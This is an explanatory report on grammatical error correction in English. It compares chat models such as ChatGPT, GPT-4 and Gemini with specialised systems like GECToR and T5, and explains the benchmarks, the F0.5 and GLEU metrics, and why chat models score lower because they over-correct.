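# General chat language models and specialised grammatical error correction systems: the evidence from English

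## What grammatical error correction is and how it is scored

Grammatical error correction (GEC) is the task of correcting the errors in a text. Its main users are language learners and their teachers, though Google has also built a corrector into Docs and Gmail. Specialised GEC systems are models trained on pairs of faulty and corrected sentences, and researchers have compared them on shared English test sets for more than a decade. General chat models such as ChatGPT and Gemini are newer to the task. They follow instructions of any kind, including requests to correct a paragraph. This report examines whether they do so as well as the specialised systems.

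Chat models given a plain instruction to fix the errors still score well below specialised systems on the English tests that reward small, exact corrections. With far more elaborate prompting, Google's Gemini 3.1-Pro came within 0.38 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, of the best fine-tuned single model on one such test (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026, *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*).

Grammatical error correction systems also have to correct spelling, punctuation and word choice, so Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2023), in *Grammatical Error Correction*, a survey of the field, think "Language Error Correction" would be a more accurate name. They also concede that there is no precise definition of an error. In practice, the task is defined by what annotators chose to correct in the shared test sets. Whether *dreamed* should become *dreamt* depends on whether the writer is aiming for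 British or American English. *I like the ice cream* is wrong if the writer means ice cream in general, but not if they mean a particular dessert. Most systems process one sentence at a time, so they often lack the context needed to settle such cases.

Errors also interact. Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, give the example *Social network plays a role*. A system that changes *network* to *networks* must also change *plays* to *play*. If it finished correcting verbs before it started on nouns, it would produce *Social networks plays a role*.

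### Two ways to correct a sentence

Here is an invented sentence of the sort an intermediate learner might write:

> My new job in hotel give me the possibility to know people from many country, which I like very much.

A minimal-edit correction changes only what is wrong and leaves the writer's other wording alone:

> My new job in a hotel gives me the possibility to know people from many countries, which I like very much.

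A fluency correction rewrites as much as is needed for the sentence to sound natural to a native reader:

> My new job at a hotel gives me the chance to meet people from all over the world, which I really enjoy.

The fluency version is better English, and someone polishing a cover letter would presumably choose it. A teacher would usually prefer the minimal version, because it shows the learner exactly which three things went wrong. The fluency version mixes those three corrections with half a dozen other changes, and the learner can't tell which changes fix mistakes and which are matters of taste. *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction* (Davis, Caines and colleagues, 2024) traces the preference for minimal edits to the guidelines that annotators of learner writing follow, which aim to help learners say what they were trying to say. Telling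 learners to say something else may discourage them, and it teaches them to avoid an error rather than correct it.

Most English test sets contain mainly small corrections, like those teachers make. Their texts came largely from classrooms, examinations and a writing-practice website, and the annotation method also discouraged larger changes. For the Singapore essays behind CoNLL-2014, annotators marked the faulty text, typed a replacement and chose one of 28 error types. *JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) classes such corpora as minimal-edit because annotators who must give every change an error code have little room to recast a clause.

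The two styles overlap, though, because any fluency correction has to include the minimal repairs. When Napoles and colleagues examined 100 sentence pairs from their own fluency corpus, they found at least one minimal edit in 69% of the corrections and a fluency edit in only 25%.

A system can fail by over-correcting, which means changing wording that was already acceptable, or by under-correcting, which means leaving an error in place. Replacing *know* with *meet* would be over-correction if the reader wanted only the errors fixed.

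### From a corrected sentence to a score

To score a system, researchers compare its output with a reference, which is a human-corrected version of the same test sentence. A program lines up the output with the original and lists the differences as edits. Each edit is an insertion, a deletion or a replacement at a particular place. The program then compares this list with the edits in the reference. If the minimal version above is the reference for the hotel sentence, it contains three edits:

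- insert *a* before *hotel*
- replace *give* with *gives*
- replace *country* with *countries*

A system's edit earns credit only if it covers the same words and makes the same change as an edit in the reference. *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and colleagues, 2019) gives the example *I often look at TV*, where the reference replaces *look at* with *watch*. A system that replaces *look at* with *see* has found the error but gets no credit for its correction.

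Two proportions come out of the comparison. Precision (P) is the share of the system's edits that match the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's edits that the system made. The field combines them in a single figure:

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

The 0.5 means that precision counts twice as heavily as recall. The 2013 CoNLL competition used F1, which weights them equally. Ng and colleagues switched to F0.5 for 2014, arguing that people will accept a grammar checker only if its suggestions are nearly always right, which implies that a wrong correction does more harm than a missed error.

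The effect is easy to see on the hotel sentence. Suppose a cautious system writes *gives* and *countries* but overlooks the missing article. It has made two edits, both right, so its precision is 1.00, its recall is 0.67 and its F0.5 is 0.91. Now suppose an eager system produces this:

> My new job in a hotel gives me the chance to meet people from many countries, which I enjoy very much.

The eager system makes six edits. Three correct the errors, and the other three replace *possibility*, *know* and *like*, changes that are not in the reference. Its precision is 0.50, its recall is 1.00 and its F0.5 is 0.56. It has written the better sentence but scores 35 points lower than the other system on the usual 0 to 100 scale. Under F1 the gap would be smaller, with 0.67 for the eager system and 0.80 for the other. A system that made only one correct edit would also score higher than the eager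 one, with an F0.5 of 0.71.

Caution pays only up to a point, though. A system that changes nothing matches nothing and scores zero. In the 2014 competition the University of Franche-Comté entered a system with a precision of 70.00, by far the highest of the 13 teams, but a recall of 1.72, and its F0.5 was 7.84. (For a whole test set the program adds up the edits from all the sentences first and works out precision and recall from the totals.)

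A chat model that polishes text while correcting it tends to have high recall, because it fixes most of the errors, and low precision, because it also changes text that had no errors. Karpo and Chernodub found this pattern in all seven models they tested with a plain instruction to correct, most of them from 2026. Researchers still disagree about whether it is fair to mark systems down for this behaviour.

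It can be hard to decide where one edit stops and the next begins. A change from *has eating* to *was eaten* could be one edit or two. If the reference treats it as one and the scoring program splits the system's output into two, a good correction counts as a failure. Two standard programs address this problem. The M2 scorer, short for MaxMatch, tries different ways of grouping a system's changes and keeps the grouping that agrees best with the reference. ERRANT aligns the original and corrected sentences using grammatical information, extracts the edits by fixed rules, and labels each with one of 25 main error types, such as determiner or verb tense. Researchers can use the labels to see, for example, that a system is good at articles and bad at prepositions. Both programs report an F0.5, but the figures are not interchangeable, and Bryant and colleagues list mixing them up among the common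 mistakes in the field.

Fluency corrections are hard to divide into separate edits, so researchers score them with GLEU, which compares sequences of one to four words instead. A system gains points when its output shares a sequence with the reference, and loses points when it keeps a sequence from the original that the reference rewrote. With the fluency version of the hotel sentence as the reference, *the chance to meet* would gain points and an unchanged *the possibility to know* would lose some. GLEU is not designed to favour cautious systems. Bryant and colleagues found that it tracked recall closely in the BEA-2019 competition, which suggests that it scores systems that make many corrections more favourably than F0.5 does.

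### The four benchmarks

Four English test sets account for most of the evidence on chat models.

| Benchmark | Writers | Sentences | References per sentence | Style | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2014 | 25 non-native students in Singapore | 1,312 | 2 | Minimal-edit | F0.5 (M2 scorer) |
| BEA-2019, development set (BEA-dev) | Learners at all levels, native undergraduates | 4,384 | 1 | Minimal-edit | F0.5 (ERRANT) |
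| BEA-2019, test set (BEA-test) | Learners at all levels, native undergraduates | 4,477 | 5 | Minimal-edit | F0.5 (ERRANT) |
| FCE | Intermediate learners taking an exam | 2,191 development, 2,695 test | 1 | Minimal-edit | F0.5 (ERRANT) |
| JFLEG | Learners taking an exam | 754 development, 747 test | 4 | Fluency | GLEU |

CoNLL-2014 is the oldest and narrowest of the competition sets. It contains 50 essays by 25 students, who each wrote one on whether people with a known genetic risk should tell their relatives and one on social media. A university lecturer and a freelance linguist, both native speakers, independently corrected every essay. Other researchers have since added 16 more sets of corrections, but the usual score uses only the original two.

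The organisers of BEA-2019, named after a workshop on educational applications, wanted a broader test set. Theirs contains writing by 334 people from around the world on about 50 topics. Most of the texts come from Write & Improve, a website where learners submit writing for automatic feedback, and the rest are essays by British and American undergraduates. Beginners, intermediate learners, advanced learners and native speakers each supply roughly a quarter of the sentences. The organisers keep the test references secret, so researchers upload their system's output to a competition website to get a score.

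FCE stands for First Certificate in English, a Cambridge examination. The full corpus contains 1,244 scripts, each corrected by one annotator, and most of it serves as training data.

JFLEG is the only one of the four corpora on which a system gets much credit for rewriting. Its sentences come from essays for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, and crowdworkers in the United States wrote four corrections of each sentence. (Napoles and colleagues give a total of 1,511 sentences, where later papers count 1,501.) Their instructions were to make each sentence sound natural to a native speaker, but to be conservative and keep the original words where they could. Even so, the average correction changed 13 characters, more than twice as many as in the other corpora that Napoles and colleagues compared. The 2023 survey repeats earlier criticisms that JFLEG is small, presents sentences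 without their context, and was not corrected by professionals.

The column of reference counts matters because people correct the same text differently. Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, collected corrections of the CoNLL-2014 essays from ten native speakers. The ten corrected one sentence, which began *To put it in the nutshell*, in ten different ways. Over all the essays, the number of edits per annotator ranged from 2,391 to 5,560. The score of the competition's winning system, from Cambridge, ranged from 23.67 to 30.70 depending on which annotator's corrections were used as the single reference.

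Those two extremes belong to the two official CoNLL annotators. When both sets of corrections were available, the same output scored 37.33, higher than with either alone. The scoring program can use a different reference for each sentence and picks whichever gives the system the highest score, so an extra reference can raise a score but not lower it. Suppose a second annotator had made the same corrections to the hotel sentence but also changed *know* to *meet*. The eager system's six edits would then include all four in the new reference, and its F0.5 would rise from 0.56 to 0.71. The cautious system would stay at 0.91, because the program would still use the first reference for it.

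This is why a score on BEA-dev, which has one reference per sentence, cannot be compared with a score on BEA-test, which has five. In *Pillars of Grammatical Error Correction*, Omelianchuk, Liubonko and colleagues (2024) ran a specialised system called GECToR-2024 on both sets, and it scored 56.3 on BEA-dev and 73.1 on BEA-test. The texts can hardly explain a gap of almost 17 points, because they come from the same sources and both sets contain 130 beginner, 100 intermediate, 70 advanced and 50 native texts. Developers also tend to tune their systems on BEA-dev, which should, if anything, raise scores there and narrow the gap.

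Mixing the two sets can badly distort a comparison between a chat model and a specialised system. In the same study, GPT-4 scored 43.0 on BEA-dev with a plain instruction, 13 points behind GECToR-2024 on the same sentences. Comparing that score with the 73.1 from BEA-test would make the gap look like 30 points. This is a realistic mistake because studies of prompting often report only BEA-dev scores. Davis and colleagues did so because the test references are not public.

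### Prompting and fine-tuning

Researchers get corrections from a general model in three main ways. In zero-shot prompting, they give it an instruction and the text. The instruction can be as short as "Fix grammatical errors for the following text", which Omelianchuk and colleagues used with Meta's Llama 2 chat models. In few-shot prompting, they add a few examples, each a faulty sentence with its correction. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on many such pairs. Unlike prompting, this changes the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training.

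A chat model fine-tuned for correction counts as a specialised system. For example, the single model that Gemini 3.1-Pro nearly matched, which scores 78.70 on BEA-test, is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2, a general model from Google. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, score higher. Omelianchuk and colleagues had already reached 81.4 with one in 2024.

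## The specialised systems up to 2022

When ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, most of the leading specialised systems followed one of two designs. Sequence-to-sequence systems write out a corrected version of the whole sentence, much as a translation program would. Sequence taggers label each word of the original with the change it needs. Both kinds leave most of a learner's wording alone, because of their training data as much as their design.

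### Correction as translation

A sequence-to-sequence system treats faulty English as one language and correct English as another. Its encoder turns the faulty sentence into numbers that represent each word in its context. Its decoder then writes the corrected sentence one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The decoder gives every possible next word a probability, which depends on the original sentence and on what it has written so far. Given the hotel sentence, it should write *My new job in* and then give *a* a higher probability than *hotel*.

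The best-known example uses T5, a general text model from Google. Google originally trained T5 to fill gaps in web text, so it needs fine-tuning before it can correct errors. In *A Simple Recipe for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction*, Rothe, Mallinson and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned five sizes of T5 for the task. The smallest, with 60 million parameters (weights), scored 65.01 on BEA-test. Each larger size scored higher, up to 75.88 for the version with 11 billion parameters.

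T5 can rewrite a sentence completely, but it mostly copies because the corrections in its training data change only about ten words in every hundred. Training raises the probability of the exact words in the human or machine correction, so it penalises a model for replacing an acceptable *possibility* with *chance*, however natural the result sounds. Some teams also built in a copy mechanism, which lets the decoder take words straight from the source. Bryant and colleagues describe a shortcut that assumes the output will match the input and works word by word only where the two differ. It makes correction almost ten times faster because these systems usually change so little.

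### Correction by tags

Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues (2020), in *GECToR*, dropped the decoder altogether. Their system, built at the writing-software company Grammarly, works like this:

1. An encoder reads the sentence and represents each word in its context.
2. One output layer estimates whether each word is wrong, and another gives each word a probability for every tag on a fixed list of 5,000.
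3. The program carries out the change that each word's most probable tag specifies.
4. The changed sentence goes back through the model for another pass, because some corrections depend on others.

The list contains one tag for keeping a word and one for deleting it. Another 1,167 tags each append a particular word, and 3,802 each replace the current word with a particular word. The last 29 make grammatical changes, such as turning a plural noun into a singular or *go* into *goes*, so the model doesn't need a separate replacement tag for every form of every verb.

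The paper runs the system on *A ten years old boy go school*. In the first pass, *ten* gets a tag that joins it to the next word with a hyphen, *go* gets the tag for the *-s* form, and the other five words get "keep".

| Pass | Sentence afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original | A ten years old boy go school |
| 1 | A ten-years old boy goes school |
| 2 | A ten-year-old boy goes to school |
| 3 | A ten-year-old boy goes to school. |

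The system could add *to* only in the second pass because each word gets only one tag per pass, and the first tag on *go* changed it to *goes*. Most sentences need fewer passes. On CoNLL-2014, one version of GECToR made 787 corrections in the first pass, 147 in the second, 22 in the third and 2 in the fourth.

Larger rewrites are awkward for a system like this. To turn *from many country* into *from all over the world*, GECToR would have to replace *many* with *all* and *country* with *over*, append *the* in the next pass, and append *world* in the one after that. The two intermediate versions would be nonsensical, and each new word would need its own tag. As *An Extended Sequence Tagging Vocabulary for Grammatical Error Correction* (2023) points out, GECToR can also correct a misspelling only if the right word is in its list, and it has to learn each word's many possible misspellings. The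 paper added a tag that sends the word to a spellchecker.

The fixed list is only a small limitation on a minimal-edit test, though. Its 5,000 tags cover 98.1% of the errors in CoNLL-2014, since annotators mostly make the small, common changes that the list contains.

Two settings that GECToR's developers added after training also limit how many changes it makes. One raises the probability of "keep" for every word. The other leaves a sentence unchanged unless the model's estimated probability that it contains an error is high enough. The developers chose the values that gave the best F0.5 on BEA-dev. On CoNLL-2014 the settings raised the precision of the best single version from 66.7 to 77.5 and cut its recall from 49.9 to 40.2, for a gain of 2.8 points in F0.5. GECToR could already correct more errors than it does, but its developers limited it because F0.5 gives more weight to precision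 than to recall.

Tagging is also fast, because the model labels all the words at once. Omelianchuk and colleagues measured 0.40 seconds for GECToR with five passes, against 4.35 seconds for a translation-style system that processed 12 candidate sentences in parallel. That system took 0.71 seconds with only one candidate, so the claimed tenfold speed-up applies only to the comparison with 12 candidates.

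### The training data

Both designs learn from much the same collections of corrected learner writing.

| Corpus | Writers | Sentences for training | Source of the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang-8 | Users of a language-exchange website | 1.03 million | Other users |
| cLang-8 | Users of the same website | 2.4 million | A correction model |
| NUCLE | Undergraduates in Singapore | 57,100 | One annotator per essay |
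| FCE | Intermediate learners taking an exam | 28,300 | One annotator per script |
| BEA-2019 training set | Learners using Write & Improve | 34,300 | One annotator per essay |

Lang-8 is large but messy. Its volunteers paraphrase freely, miss errors and sometimes add new ones. Rothe and colleagues found *It is cloudy or rainy recently* paired with the "correction" *It is It's been cloudy or and rainy recently*, which contains both the old words and their replacements.

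Developers usually train on the noisy data first and the clean data last. GECToR starts with 9 million artificial examples, made by inserting errors into text automatically. It then trains on real sentences from Lang-8, NUCLE, FCE and the BEA-2019 set, but only those that contain errors. The last stage uses the BEA-2019 set alone, including the third of its sentences that need no correction. The best single version's F0.5 on CoNLL-2014 was 49.9 after the first stage, 59.7 after the second and 62.5 after the third. Tarnavskyi, Chernodub and Omelianchuk (2022), in *Ensembling and Knowledge Distilling of Large Sequence Taggers for Grammatical Error Correction*, observed that too many error-free sentences make a tagger edit too rarely and lower its overall quality.

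Rothe and colleagues cleaned the data instead. They trained a large multilingual corrector, with English examples from FCE and the BEA-2019 set, and used its output to replace the volunteers' corrections in Lang-8. In the resulting dataset, cLang-8, the share of words changed fell from about 15% to 10%. A 220-million-parameter T5 scored 59.14 on BEA-test after training on Lang-8 alone, 67.12 after further training on FCE and the BEA-2019 set, and 69.38 after training on cLang-8 alone. Further training on FCE and the BEA-2019 set did not improve the cLang-8 model, presumably because the corrector that produced cLang-8 had already learned from them. Systems trained on cLang-8 therefore indirectly learn the preference of those corpora's annotators for small corrections.

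### Keeping the edits that several models agree on

Different models make different mistakes, so an edit that two of them propose independently is more likely to be right. Kantor, Katz and colleagues measured this for two systems in *Learning to combine Grammatical Error Corrections* (2019). Among replacements that fit no grammatical label, edits that both systems proposed had a precision of 0.67, while edits that only one proposed had a precision of 0.17 or 0.28, depending on the system.

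The original GECToR ensembles averaged the models' probabilities for each tag, which works only if all the models share a list of tags. Tarnavskyi and colleagues had the models vote on finished edits, so that the method could combine models of any design. The program collects every edit that any model proposes, counts how many models proposed it, and keeps those with enough votes. Four taggers on BEA-dev gave these results:

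| Votes needed | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.21 | 41.68 | 40.50 |
| 2 | 55.02 | 43.14 | 52.15 |
| 3 | 64.48 | 37.49 | 56.36 |
| 4 | 71.71 | 27.89 | 54.57 |

Raising the threshold filters out unusual suggestions, including any good ones that only one model found. An ensemble of this kind is even more conservative than its members, which raises its F0.5 score up to a point.

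Qorib, Na and Ng (2022), in *Frustratingly Easy System Combination for Grammatical Error Correction*, replaced the simple count with a small statistical classifier called ESC. ESC estimates the probability that each proposed edit is correct, using the edit's error type and which systems proposed it, but not the actual words. It could learn to give more weight to one system's spelling edits and another's article edits. On BEA-test, the researchers combined T5, two versions of GECToR and three older translation-style systems. The best of the six scored 72.66 alone, and the combination scored 79.90, with a precision of 86.65.

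### Scores by 2022

| System | Design | CoNLL-2014 | BEA-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR, best single model (2020) | Tagger | 65.3 | 72.4 |
| GECToR, three models (2020) | Averaged taggers | 66.5 | 73.6 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters (2021) | Sequence-to-sequence | 68.75 | 75.88 |
| Tarnavskyi and colleagues (2022) | Three taggers, voting | 65.3 | 76.05 |
| ESC (2022) | Five or six mixed systems | 69.51 | 79.90 |

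The winning system of the 2014 competition scored 37.33 on CoNLL-2014, so the best score almost doubled in eight years. By 2024 an ensemble had reached 72.8. T5's 68.75 is not quite comparable with the other figures in its column because, as Qorib and colleagues note, it relies on an expanded set of references that includes alternative corrections suggested by teams in the competition. With those references, ESC scores 72.28.

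The 770-million-parameter T5 and the best single GECToR scored within 0.3 points of each other on BEA-test. T5 had much higher recall (66.75, against 53.90 for GECToR), but GECToR's higher precision offset this. T5 edited more freely than GECToR, though less freely than the chat models that followed.

### Better than humans on paper

Qorib and Ng (2022), in *Grammatical Error Correction: Are We There Yet?*, compared the two designs with human annotators, using the ten sets of corrections that Bryant and Ng had collected for the CoNLL-2014 essays. The annotators' average F0.5 was 72.58 when each was scored against the other nine. Against the same groups of nine references, the 770-million-parameter T5 scored 78.63 and an ensemble of two GECToR models scored 80.91.

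The same two systems failed completely on many sentences. Even with nine references to match, T5 scored zero on 9.1% of the CoNLL-2014 sentences and GECToR on 12.8%. The researchers then looked at 100 of the lowest-scoring sentences from BEA-dev and found several kinds of error that the systems tended to miss:

- **Unnatural phrasing.** For *The first place was gotting by us*, the reference has *We won first place*. T5 wrote *was got by us*, and GECToR changed nothing.
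- **Meaning.** Both systems left *get alone with his or her companion* in a sentence about enjoying a trip, where the writer clearly meant *get along*.
- **Context from other sentences.** After a sentence about privately owned cars, a learner wrote *private care are not "sustainables"*. Both systems produced *private care is not "sustainable"*, which is grammatical and wrong.

Some of the examples are less convincing. The researchers count both systems' change of *There are a little kitchen, a great bedroom...* to *There is* as a failure, although many native speakers would say *There is*. They also lacked the computing resources to run the largest T5, which might have caught more errors. But both systems were also weak on two test sets of ordinary website text, where T5 scored 39.80 and 28.51, and GECToR 42.67 and 33.07.

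A system can beat the human average and still miss errors that any fluent reader would notice, because the human score measures agreement between annotators. That score was only 45.91 with one reference instead of nine. If a passage contains ten errors and a human corrects them all, but words three of the corrections in a way that nobody else chose, precision, recall and F0.5 are all 0.70. A system that corrects only the six most routine errors, all in the usual way, has a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.60 and an F0.5 of 0.88.

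Real annotators do disagree most about the kinds of correction that the system in this example avoids. Bryant and Ng found much higher agreement on noun endings, which offer few options, than on word choice, which offers many. A cautious system that corrects only endings, articles and spelling loses some recall but avoids most of the disagreements that lower the human score. Its training also does little to encourage other corrections. Qorib and Ng suspect that the systems miss unnatural phrases because annotators, told to make minimal edits, rarely corrected them in the training data.

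## The first tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

Between March and July 2023, four research groups tested OpenAI models on the English benchmarks. The models scored well below specialised systems on minimal-edit test sets, mainly because they changed too much. On JFLEG they scored about as high as the specialised systems, or higher. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, but much newer models show the same pattern.

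### A hundred sentences, entered by hand

The earliest test, reported in *ChatGPT or Grammarly?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), used only 100 sentences from CoNLL-2014, which the researchers entered into ChatGPT by hand. After a few trials, they settled on one prompt, which asked ChatGPT to "do grammatical error correction" on every sentence they typed. When a sentence looked like a question or a request, ChatGPT sometimes responded to it instead of correcting it.

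For comparison, they ran GECToR and Grammarly's commercial checker on the same sentences. They accepted Grammarly's corrections of outright errors but not its style suggestions, and reran the checker until it found nothing more.

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F0.5, short sentences | F0.5, medium | F0.5, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR | 71.2 | 38.4 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 58.9 | 61.5 |
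| Grammarly | 67.3 | 51.1 | 63.3 | 62.1 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| ChatGPT | 51.2 | 62.8 | 53.1 | 60.0 | 50.7 | 53.0 |

ChatGPT made more of the reference's corrections than the other systems did, but only about half of its edits matched the reference. Wu and colleagues concluded that it does particularly badly on long sentences. Their figures only partly support this. ChatGPT nearly caught up with Grammarly on the shortest third of the sentences, but it scored lowest on the middle third, and each third contains only about 33 sentences. The paper describes the choice of the 100 sentences as sequential in one place and random in another. If it was sequential, the sentences probably came from about four essays, since the average essay in the set has 26 sentences.

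One learner wrote that exercising *is helpful for family potential disease*. GECToR left the phrase alone, and Grammarly changed the end to *a family's potential disease*. ChatGPT wrote *is helpful in preventing potential family diseases*, which is presumably what the learner meant. It also unnecessarily replaced *chances* with *opportunities* later in the sentence.

As a check on what the other two systems had missed, the researchers ran Grammarly over their output. This raised GECToR's recall by 16.5 points and ChatGPT's by only 0.8, so ChatGPT had left few errors that Grammarly could correct. Two annotators then counted the problems in 20 of the sentences:

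| System | Errors missed | Errors corrected wrongly | Over-corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Grammarly | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 3 | 3 | 30 |

The annotators counted any change beyond those in the reference as an over-correction, so some of the 30 may be reasonable alternatives. Wu and colleagues took the counts as evidence that automatic scores severely underestimate ChatGPT, but a sample of twenty sentences can only suggest this.

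### ChatGPT on three full test sets

A larger study followed in April 2023. In *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?*, Fang, Yang and colleagues ran gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to programmers, on all of CoNLL-2014, BEA-test and the JFLEG test set.

They first prompted the model to correct any grammatical errors while keeping the original sentence structure as far as possible. The replies often contained explanations and had no consistent format. They then prompted it to understand the whole sentence first, work through its errors "step by step", and give only the corrected sentence between two tags. The second prompt raised F0.5 from 50.3 to 51.7 on CoNLL-2014 and from 34.4 to 36.1 on BEA-test.

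Fang and colleagues credit the gain to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in steps before it answers. But their prompt also forbade explanations, so the model could not write out any steps. The tags may account for most of the gain by keeping stray text out of the output, since the scoring program would count such text as wrong edits.

They then added one, three or five examples, picked at random from development data.

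| System | JFLEG GLEU | CoNLL-2014 P | R | F0.5 | BEA-test P | R | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR | 58.6 | 75.6 | 44.5 | 66.3 | 76.7 | 57.8 | 71.9 |
| T5, 770 million parameters | 62.8 | 72.2 | 51.4 | 66.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 72.0 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 61.4 | 50.2 | 59.0 | 51.7 | 32.1 | 70.5 | 36.1 |
| ChatGPT, 1 example | 59.7 | 52.0 | 58.1 | 53.1 | 34.6 | 69.7 | 38.4 |
| ChatGPT, 3 examples | 63.5 | 51.3 | 62.4 | 53.2 | 34.0 | 70.2 | 37.9 |
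| ChatGPT, 5 examples | 62.5 | 50.9 | 61.8 | 52.8 | 32.4 | 69.9 | 36.3 |

On both minimal-edit sets, ChatGPT had higher recall but much lower precision than both specialised systems. Examples improved its results slightly, but adding more did not reliably improve them further.

The BEA-test scores are suspiciously low. Two other groups got between 49.66 and 57.41 from OpenAI models on the same test set that year. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (Park, Do and Lee, 2025) later reported 54.6 for a newer version of GPT-3.5, even with Fang and colleagues' prompt rewritten to make the model over-correct. ChatGPT did badly on BEA-test, but probably not as badly as the gap of about 34 points behind T5 suggests.

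On JFLEG, by contrast, ChatGPT given three examples beat T5 and came within 1.2 points of the best specialised system, which scored 64.7 after training on artificial errors. It also beat the human annotators' score of 62.37, which, like the human score on CoNLL-2014, measures how much annotators agree with one another.

Fang and colleagues also scored the systems against the ten sets of corrections that Bryant and Ng had collected for CoNLL-2014. ChatGPT's best score rose to 71.73, just below the human average of 72.58. T5 reached 81.19, so the gap between the two systems narrowed from 13.6 points to 9.5 with the extra corrections.

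Three postgraduate students rated the output of ChatGPT, GECToR, T5 and Grammarly on 150 CoNLL-2014 sentences (the 50 shortest, the 50 longest and 50 of medium length). They scored each correction from 1 to 5 for fluency and noted whether it kept to minimal edits, over-corrected or missed errors. ChatGPT was the most fluent at every length and missed the fewest errors. It also over-corrected the most and was the least likely to keep to minimal edits, especially in short sentences. In longer sentences, it rewrote less and missed more errors.

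The reference and the other three systems left one short sentence, *It can make people become closer as well*, unchanged. ChatGPT changed it to *It can bring people closer together as well* and scored 5 for fluency, while the others scored 4. In a much longer sentence, ChatGPT replaced *while* with *and*, which weakened the logic, and it scored 3 compared with 4 for the others.

### Whole documents

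A model that can read an entire essay should be better at correcting errors that depend on context. Fang and colleagues tested this by giving ChatGPT whole texts, with no examples. They compared it with a specialised system from 2021 that takes the preceding sentence into account.

| Test set | ChatGPT P | R | F0.5 | Specialised system P | R | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2014 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 64.6 | 28.7 | 51.6 |
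| FCE test | 46.3 | 49.9 | 47.0 | 65.4 | 44.2 | 59.7 |
| BEA-dev | 47.7 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 62.6 | 40.7 | 56.6 |

ChatGPT did worse on all three, and adding an example document lowered its BEA-dev score to 44.6. Fang and colleagues suspected that it could not keep track of agreement, tense and reference across sentences.

Their own breakdown by error type mostly does not support this explanation. On BEA-dev, ChatGPT's F0.5 was 5.1 points below the specialised system's for subject-verb agreement, 15.5 below for verb forms and 18.3 below for punctuation. Yet its recall was higher for all three, meaning that it corrected more of these errors. It scored lower because more of its other changes did not match the reference. The verb tense results fit their explanation slightly better, since the two systems had about equal recall. For the most part, though, the document scores repeat the pattern from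 single sentences and provide little evidence of how well ChatGPT used the context.

### GPT-4 and the JFLEG record

The first two studies tested only ChatGPT. In *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction*, Coyne, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2023) tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) and text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that follows instructions but completes text rather than chatting. They treated the task as revision, so the models could rewrite a sentence as long as they kept its meaning.

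They chose their prompt by trying ten instructions on the JFLEG development set, and the wording made a large difference. GPT-4 scored 60.1 with the best instruction, which asked it to fix all grammatical and spelling errors and to copy any sentence that had none. Although JFLEG is a fluency benchmark, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 24.5, with "Make this sound more fluent", presumably because it then rewrote far more than JFLEG's annotators had. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 on eight of the ten instructions, but GPT-4 did better on the one that worked best for both models.

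With some of the weaker prompts, the models also added notes such as "(no change)", or wrote that a sentence had no errors instead of returning it. The final prompt, which included two examples, largely eliminated these problems.

| System | BEA-test F0.5 | JFLEG test GLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 49.66 | 63.40 |
| GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) | 52.79 | 65.02 |
| Specialised system | 72.9 | 61.61 |

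The specialised system is a version of GECToR for BEA-test and a different system for JFLEG. GPT-4 scored 65.02 on JFLEG, the highest score reported until then, but only 0.3 points above the previous best of 64.7. On BEA-test, it scored 20 points below the specialised system.

Coyne and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to compare five versions of each of 200 sentences, half from BEA-dev and half from the JFLEG test set. Three people scored every comparison from 0 to 10. The researchers converted these scores to a scale from 0 to 1:

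| Version | BEA-dev F0.5 | BEA-dev rating | JFLEG GLEU | JFLEG rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected sentence | 0 | 0.449 | 36.51 | 0.465 |
| Human reference | 83.97 | 0.706 | 54.63 | 0.712 |
| Specialised system | 39.14 | 0.568 | 57.70 | 0.662 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.87 | 0.769 | 63.02 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4 | 37.99 | 0.788 | 63.78 | 0.809 |

The raters preferred both GPT models to the specialised systems and even to the human references. The difference between the two GPT models was not statistically significant. In one typical case, a learner described *a trip that I have recently been to and the place is Agra*. The human annotator changed the end to *been on and the place I visited was Agra*, and this version scored 3.66 out of 10. GPT-4's version, *This reminds me of a recent trip I took to Agra*, scored 10.

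The instructions favoured this kind of rewriting because they told raters to look for natural, fluent sentences that kept the original meaning. The raters were also lenient about meaning. One source sentence read *If the film doesn't arrive on time, it immediately*, with the verb missing. GPT-3.5's guess, *will be cancelled*, scored 9.66, and GPT-4's guess, *will be shown*, scored 4. The human annotator's version, which left the fragment unchanged, scored 1.33.

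The human reference was still clearly preferred to the GPT models' corrections on 23 of the 200 sentences. In *By the time up everyone should be gathered up*, for example, the annotator saw that the writer meant *When the time is up*, but GPT-4 left the obvious error *By the time up* in place, even though it often rewrites too much.

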